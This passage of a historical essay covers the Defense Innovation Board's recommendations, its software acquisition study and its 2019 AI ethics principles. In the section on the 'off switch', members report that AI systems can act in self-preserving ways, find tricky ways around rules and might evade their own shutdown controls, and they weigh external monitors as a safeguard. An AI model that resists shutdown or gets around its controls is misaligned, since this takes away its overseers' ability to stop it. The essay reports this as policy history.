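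The proposal changed before the board voted on it. In January its title had called for a "Global and Secure Repository", but by July 12 it called for a "New Approach to Data Collection, Sharing, and Analysis". According to the Defense Innovation Board's July minutes, Murray said that feedback after the April debate had helped shape the revision, and McQuade clarified that the data would not all be stored on one machine. Grant warned that organizations that rely on data tend to favor whatever is easy to count. Murray agreed, giving the example of special forces, whose paper notes from conversations with local people never reach the next unit. The proposal passed unanimously. Of the twelve recommendations, it is the clearest case of public debate affecting the text.

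### Where the ideas came from

A member who argued well for a proposal may not have come up with it. Of the six proposals with a known October speaker, four had a different first speaker in January. Sunstein presented the proposal for a chief innovation officer in October, but the January minutes record no remark from him on it, although he was in the room.

Staff may have written much of the list. Marcuse read out the texts, but neither the minutes nor the fact sheet shows who drafted them. Schmidt gave Grant a text to sharpen, and Murray described the data proposal as the product of a subcommittee, so members did at least some of the work.

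The department's reactions may also have shaped the list. In October Levine had proposed a "digital ROTC", modeled on the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, in which the military would pay cyber specialists' college tuition in return for service. Carter did not endorse it later that month, according to Defense News' *Carter to create chief innovation officer position* (2016), and it is missing from the January fact sheet.

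Officers and other staff told the board about many of the problems. The best-known example comes from an air operations center in Qatar that Schmidt toured in October 2016 (Eddins, 2018, *Changing The Story*). Planners there used a spreadsheet and a whiteboard to match 40 to 50 tanker aircraft with the 250 to 300 fighters that needed fuel. Murray told the April meeting that the department had bought software for a job at the center, that it did not work, and that a few programmers could have fixed it in days. This is a strong argument for putting programmers in each command, but the board already believed in that idea before the trip, and Hoffman had presented it on October 5.

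Some ideas already had supporters inside the department. Bob Work, the deputy secretary, had spoken extensively about AI before McQuade proposed a center for it. Pellerin (2016) reported in *Carter to Implement 3 Recommendations from Defense Innovation Board* that Carter's own personnel reforms included talent exchanges with companies and scholarships for science and engineering students. Sunstein acknowledged that purchasing reform was a "time-honored" subject, but said the board's approach differed by focusing on existing waivers. It is harder to tell how much the board drew on earlier advisory panels, because nobody cited one while debating the eleven proposals.

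The members' objections show their experience better than their proposals do. A capable staff could have written a recommendation to hire more programmers or buy more computing power, but is less likely to have prepared Pahlka's reservation about the first item on the board's list or McRaven's story about the bomb-prediction tools.

### What the department adopted

On October 28, 2016, ten weeks before the board voted on the proposals, Carter announced that he would carry out three of them. He promised to recruit more computer scientists, invest in machine learning and create the post of chief innovation officer. The AI center became a "virtual center of excellence" that would use prizes and ambitious targets to attract researchers. The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental would lead it. Carter did not say who would be innovation officer or when the job would begin, and Federal News Network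 reported that its duties "aren't fully defined". Pahlka's comments about authority in January concerned a decision Carter had already made.

Mattis, his successor, reviewed the recommendations again and by July 2017 had left the innovation post to his deputy. Marcuse told the board that other people in the department were already doing similar work. Schmidt did not mention the post in his long written statement to Congress in April 2018. Pahlka's doubt looks well founded, although the change of secretary may have hurt the idea more than any flaw in its design.

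The whiteboard problem led to the quickest result. Lieutenant Colonel Enrique Oti was already redesigning software for air operations centers when the head of the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental called him about what the board had seen. Six Air Force programmers, working with the company Pivotal Labs, launched a planning tool within 120 days for about $1.5 million. Oti estimated the tool paid for itself after seven days of use, because better routes required fewer tanker flights. Kessel Run, the Air Force's wider effort to modernize these centers, had trained more than 70 airmen by April 2018, but Schmidt told Congress it still had no permanent positions.

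Progress on software careers was slower. In January 2018 the board voted again for a separate career field, this time covering innovation as well as science and engineering, Ferdinando reported. Three months later Schmidt testified that the department had "shockingly few" software people and that too many officials did not know they already had flexible purchasing powers. In March 2020 he still complained that the board's efforts to bring in software talent involved only hundreds of people in an organization of three million.

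The department eventually created an AI center close to the one the board had proposed. In July 2017 Marcuse reported that the deputy secretary had asked the board for a detailed plan, and on June 27, 2018, the department established the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. *JAIC*, an article from the AI governance research organization GovAI, traces the center to the board's October 2016 recommendation. The request for a plan supports that account, though Work's earlier advocacy and Project Maven had also pushed the department in that direction.

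The board's influence is harder to trace in computing and data. By April 2018 the department had decided to adopt cloud computing throughout, as the tenth proposal urged. In March 2020 Laughlin, the board's designated federal officer, listed further steps, including an Air Force plan to invest $9 billion in digital and cloud systems if the money became available. According to the board's transcript, she described them only as "relevant to" the recommendations, which leaves open whether the Air Force would have made the same plan without the board.

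## What did the members contribute to the software study and the AI ethics principles?

The board started with short recommendations and moved on to long reports. According to the board's transcript, Schmidt said in Austin in March 2020 that members had at first wanted to write no reports "because we figured nobody would read them", but that the government had begun requiring them. In January 2018 he had announced the first big report, a study of software that Congress had ordered. That July, the department asked for ethics principles for AI. McQuade and Murray led the software study together, and McQuade led the work on the AI principles.

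### The two subcommittees

On October 31, 2019, members met at Georgetown University and voted on six proposals. According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, the subcommittee on workforce, behavior and culture, which Pahlka co-chaired, brought two: "Workforce Now", a plan to make better use of service members' existing digital skills, and a campaign to prepare the armed forces for AI. The science and technology subcommittee, still under McQuade and Murray, brought the other four, which covered the AI ethics principles, a revision to the software study, better-connected command networks, and a security design known as zero trust.

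AI ethics therefore went to the group that handled networks and software, rather than the one where Grant, the psychologist, had been prominent. This may partly explain why so much of the principles concerns testing, documentation and shutdown controls.

The member who knew a subject best often presented it. DelBene, from Microsoft, led the July 2019 discussion of zero trust, the practice of assuming that intruders may already be inside a network and giving each user as little access as possible. Medin and Sirangelo presented the proposal on command networks. But members also worked across subcommittees, and by March 2020 DelBene was presenting for the workforce group.

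Lander's project for the board, on the military's tissue samples, was especially close to his own field. The Joint Pathology Center held more than 55 million glass slides. Lander, who had toured its warehouse, told the Austin meeting how new methods could read the activity of many genes from a single slide. Schmidt asked whether century-old samples were worth the trouble, since recent data is usually more useful. Lander agreed that it usually is, but said the archive covered diseases that people no longer catch, such as the 1918 flu. Members voted for a pilot that would scan one to two million slides in a year.

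### Who wrote the software study

Congress ordered the study in the defense authorization act for 2018 to get advice on changing the laws and regulations that governed how the department bought and developed software. *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019) lists six authors. Four were board members: McQuade and Murray, who were the study's co-chairs, Medin, and Pahlka. The two from outside the board were Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist and the first head of the CIA-backed investment fund In-Q-Tel, and Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the defense company Anduril.

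Bess Dopkeen, the cost analyst who had briefed the board in 2017, was the first study director, and Jeff Boleng succeeded her. Ten working groups also wrote reports on subjects such as contracts, testing and security approvals. The study prints these in an appendix labeled "DIB remix", evidently after some reworking.

There is better evidence of members' own writing here than for the first recommendations. McQuade, Medin and Murray are named on *Defense Innovation Board Do's and Don'ts for Software* (2018), a working paper that compared the department's habits with better ones and listed the rules that obstructed change. The copy dated November 1, 2018, is version 0.7. The team published a series of these drafts, discussed them with officials, contractors and congressional staff, and revised them. McQuade told MeriTalk, in *Defense Innovation Board Calls for Overhaul in DoD Software Acquisition*,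 that they had tried to do the study "the way you do software". The board released the report on March 21, 2019, according to McCarthy, Owren-Wiest and Parnell (2019), in *A New Approach to DoD Software Development and Acquisition*, and the final version followed on May 3.

### What the study proposed

*Software Is Never Done* acknowledged that little of its advice was new. It said that a 1987 study led by the computer scientist Fred Brooks "pretty much said it all", and its list of frequently asked questions began by confirming that others had recommended all this before. The authors hoped that two years of public discussion, along with draft legislation and a plan naming who should do what, would succeed where earlier reports had not.

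Their main complaint was that the department bought software as if it were an aircraft carrier. Officials spent years writing requirements, chose a contractor and accepted the product once it met the list, by which time users often needed something else. The authors wanted teams to release a small working version early and keep improving it. Their ten main proposals fell into four groups:

- **Rules and money:** a new purchasing route for software, and a single budget category to cover its development, production and upkeep.
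- **Shared tools:** common computing infrastructure in each service, automated testing, and security approvals that one program could accept from another.
- **People:** units of military and civilian programmers in each service, and hands-on training for the managers who buy software.
- **Buying and building:** access to source code, security from the start, and lists of desired features in place of rigid requirements.

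Several of these build on the January 2017 recommendations, notably Medin's on software security, McQuade's on computing power, and the plan to put programmers in each major command.

Sunstein had earlier advised making more use of existing waivers in purchasing law, but the board went further. McQuade and colleagues agreed that good teams could succeed under the existing rules, and cited the Air Force's Kessel Run as an example, but said that doing so took enormous effort. They asked Congress for new rules so that ordinary programs could succeed too.

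Pahlka's contribution is harder to separate from the others'. She had been the board's advocate for software careers, and the study called for making software development a high-priority career track. Its advice to judge programs by their value to users rather than by compliance with requirements would also have been familiar to her as the founder of Code for America. But the authors signed the report jointly, and Murray or Medin could easily have written either passage.

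### What came of it

Boleng briefed the board in October 2019 on the department's work toward a purchasing pathway and a budget category for software. In March 2020 Schmidt said that Ellen Lord, the department's head of acquisition, was "very, very focused" on the study. In October 2020 the department issued rules for a software acquisition pathway, the clearest match with one of the ten proposals.

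The department made slower progress on training. Congress asked the board to assess that progress, and Murray presented the assessment in Austin, where members approved it unanimously. In a training plan that August, the Department of Defense (2020) cited the study but called the task "challenging" because its existing courses contained too little about modern software methods to draw on.

The board itself also revised one of the ten proposals. Its April 2018 draft said that every system built specially for the department should "include source code as a deliverable", Inside Defense reported. By 2019 the wording was softer in one respect, calling for "access" to the code "with appropriate IP rights". This was closer to the distinction between access and ownership that Medin had drawn in 2016. But the department would still have needed enough of the code and tools to rebuild a working program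 itself.

Murray brought the proposal back to the board in October 2019, within six months of its publication as a main recommendation. Under an agenda item labeled "Feedback", he offered a clarification, and members unanimously passed the revised version. The minutes include neither the feedback nor the new wording, so it is unclear whether the board narrowed its demand or only explained it better.

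### Drafting the AI ethics principles

McQuade, a physicist who had spent years managing industrial research, had no obvious qualification for writing about the ethics of war, and neither did most of his colleagues. The board partly made up for this by consulting widely for 15 months.

The board heard from more than 100 people, including retired four-star generals, AI entrepreneurs and human rights lawyers, and received almost 200 pages of public comments, according to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019). The AI researchers it heard from included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon*. McQuade's team also gathered views at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. AI experts and opponents of lethal autonomous robots spoke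 at the public session at Stanford in April 2019.

The department also contributed through monthly meetings of an informal working group of its own people and representatives of partner nations (Department of Defense, 2019). Officials, intelligence staff and academics took part in two exercises that tested the principles, partly to see how they might affect decisions in combat. The board relied on existing legal sources, including the Geneva Conventions and the department's 2015 manual on the law of war.

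The board started with 25 draft principles and cut them to five. Federal News Network, in *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*, printed the approved text, which comes to this:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and answer for how the department builds and uses AI, and for the results.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
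- **Traceable:** technical experts understand how the systems work and can audit their methods, data and design.
- **Reliable:** each system has a defined use, and the department tests its safety, security and robustness within that use for as long as it is in service.
- **Governable:** systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic control can shut them down if they misbehave.

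McQuade explained the second choice of word at the meeting. He warned that "in many cases the Department of Defense should not be fair", presumably because an army looks for every advantage over its enemy. The board wanted to rule out unintended bias, such as a recruiting tool that marked down women or, much worse, a targeting system that mistook civilians for fighters.

### The argument over the off switch

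Reporters described only one argument about AI at the meeting, and it was over the last principle. Under the draft, AI systems should be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior". The draft did not specify who or what would deactivate them.

Hillis, who had joined by phone, thought that was a serious omission. He said AI systems could develop behavior that their designers found very hard to predict, and that some of it was "self-preserving". He had tried to govern such systems himself and had seen them find "very tricky ways around the rules", according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*. He wanted the board to state explicitly that a human must have a reliable way to deactivate any of the department's AI systems, Defense Daily (2019) reported. If a system can learn its way around rules, it may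 also evade a shutdown rule that it applies to itself.

Schmidt proposed a compromise, and the others accepted it. The new text called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". VentureBeat quoted a version that mentioned only human disengagement, which may have been an earlier attempt at the amendment. According to the minutes, technical difficulties made the discussion difficult, which may have caused some confusion.

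Medin and McQuade gave their views to reporters after the vote. Medin said the draft had already allowed a human to switch a system off, but that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Medin himself was interested in automatic controls, and described a separate, simpler mechanism that would monitor the AI and stop it from ever doing certain things. It could be ordinary software with fixed rules, or hardware that made an action physically impossible. This would address part of Hillis's worry, because the AI would not be responsible for its own restraint. But it would work only for dangers that someone had foreseen, and Hillis was worried about behavior that nobody had predicted.

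McQuade took the principle to mean that the department must be able to notice unintended behavior and stop it. He thought it mattered less whether a person or a machine shut the system down. Schmidt sounded closer to Hillis when he spoke of "human control, human responsibility" as a line the department should not cross. But the board conceded in its recommendations that people could not be "in the loop" all the time once the department used AI on a large scale.

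Hillis wanted the text to require a human cut-off, but the amendment said "human *or* automated", so a system with only an automatic cut-off would satisfy it.

The members' arguments fit their experience. Hillis had built AI systems and talked about how they surprised him. Medin, a network engineer, compared the off switch to the safeguards that companies already put on ordinary computer systems. He expected the hardest cases to come in cyber operations, where linked systems can have effects that nobody foresees. McQuade had spent 15 months developing five general statements, and he defended their generality. The members' backgrounds explain their conclusions less well, since Hillis and Medin were both experienced engineers but trusted different safeguards.

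The minutes also list Murray, Rus and Pahlka among the main speakers but do not record their arguments, and the press reports do not quote them on the subject. This gap matters most for Murray and Rus, whose own research dealt with autonomous systems. After the discussion, all twelve members present approved the principles.

### Objections to the principles

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and similar groups rejected the whole project, doubting that any military use of AI could be ethical. Breaking Defense pointed out that the first principle was vaguer than a ban and could conceivably allow a weapon that chose to kill on its own, as long as people remained responsible for it. McQuade replied that the board had been as concerned with non-combat systems as with combat ones, and that new technology did not remove human responsibility: "You definitely can't say 'the machine screwed up, oh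 well.'" His reply is a good answer on who should take the blame after an accident, but it does not address whether the department should build such a weapon.

Members also defended the principles by pointing to the military's record. Medin praised the military's engineering reviews and its efforts to limit civilian casualties, and the board wrote that American nuclear-powered warships had sailed for more than five decades without a reactor accident. The comparison is weaker than it looks because naval engineers understand in detail how a reactor will behave, whereas Hillis had just told his colleagues that designers of AI systems often cannot predict what those systems will do.

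The complaints about members' business ties also apply to the principles, since executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook sat on the board and loose principles cost suppliers less than strict ones. There is no sign that anyone weakened the text for that reason. The only change members made in public came from Hillis, who wanted the text to be stricter.

Other outsiders liked the principles but worried about how they would be put into practice. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called them a milestone but said "the real challenge of adoption and implementation is just beginning" (CNAS, 2019, *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield*). It thought the department would need more technical experts and the support of senior officers. Brookings, in *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, expected the department to carry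 out many of the recommendations, though they were not binding.

### The department's version, and 2026

The department adopted its own version of the five principles in February 2020. About a week later, Schmidt told the Austin meeting that he expected the principles to become the standard by which people judged other countries.

The department changed the wording, however, and removed Hillis's amendment. The text reproduced by the blog Ethical Psychology requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" and does not mention humans or automatic controls. On this point, which the board had argued about, the text is almost the same as the draft Hillis had objected to. The department also dropped the word "escalatory", which had drawn attention to the danger of a machine making a conflict worse, and replaced "unintended harm or disruption"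 with the broader "unintended consequences". In the principle on reliability, it replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness", so the text no longer explicitly required tests of how well a system copes with unexpected conditions. But the department also changed the board's "should" to "will", which made the principles a commitment instead of advice.

The principles seem to be formally in force in 2026, but the evidence is limited. The technology website Tech Jacks Solutions describes them as "not rescinded" but lists as an unanswered question which of them the department's purchasing teams still have to follow.
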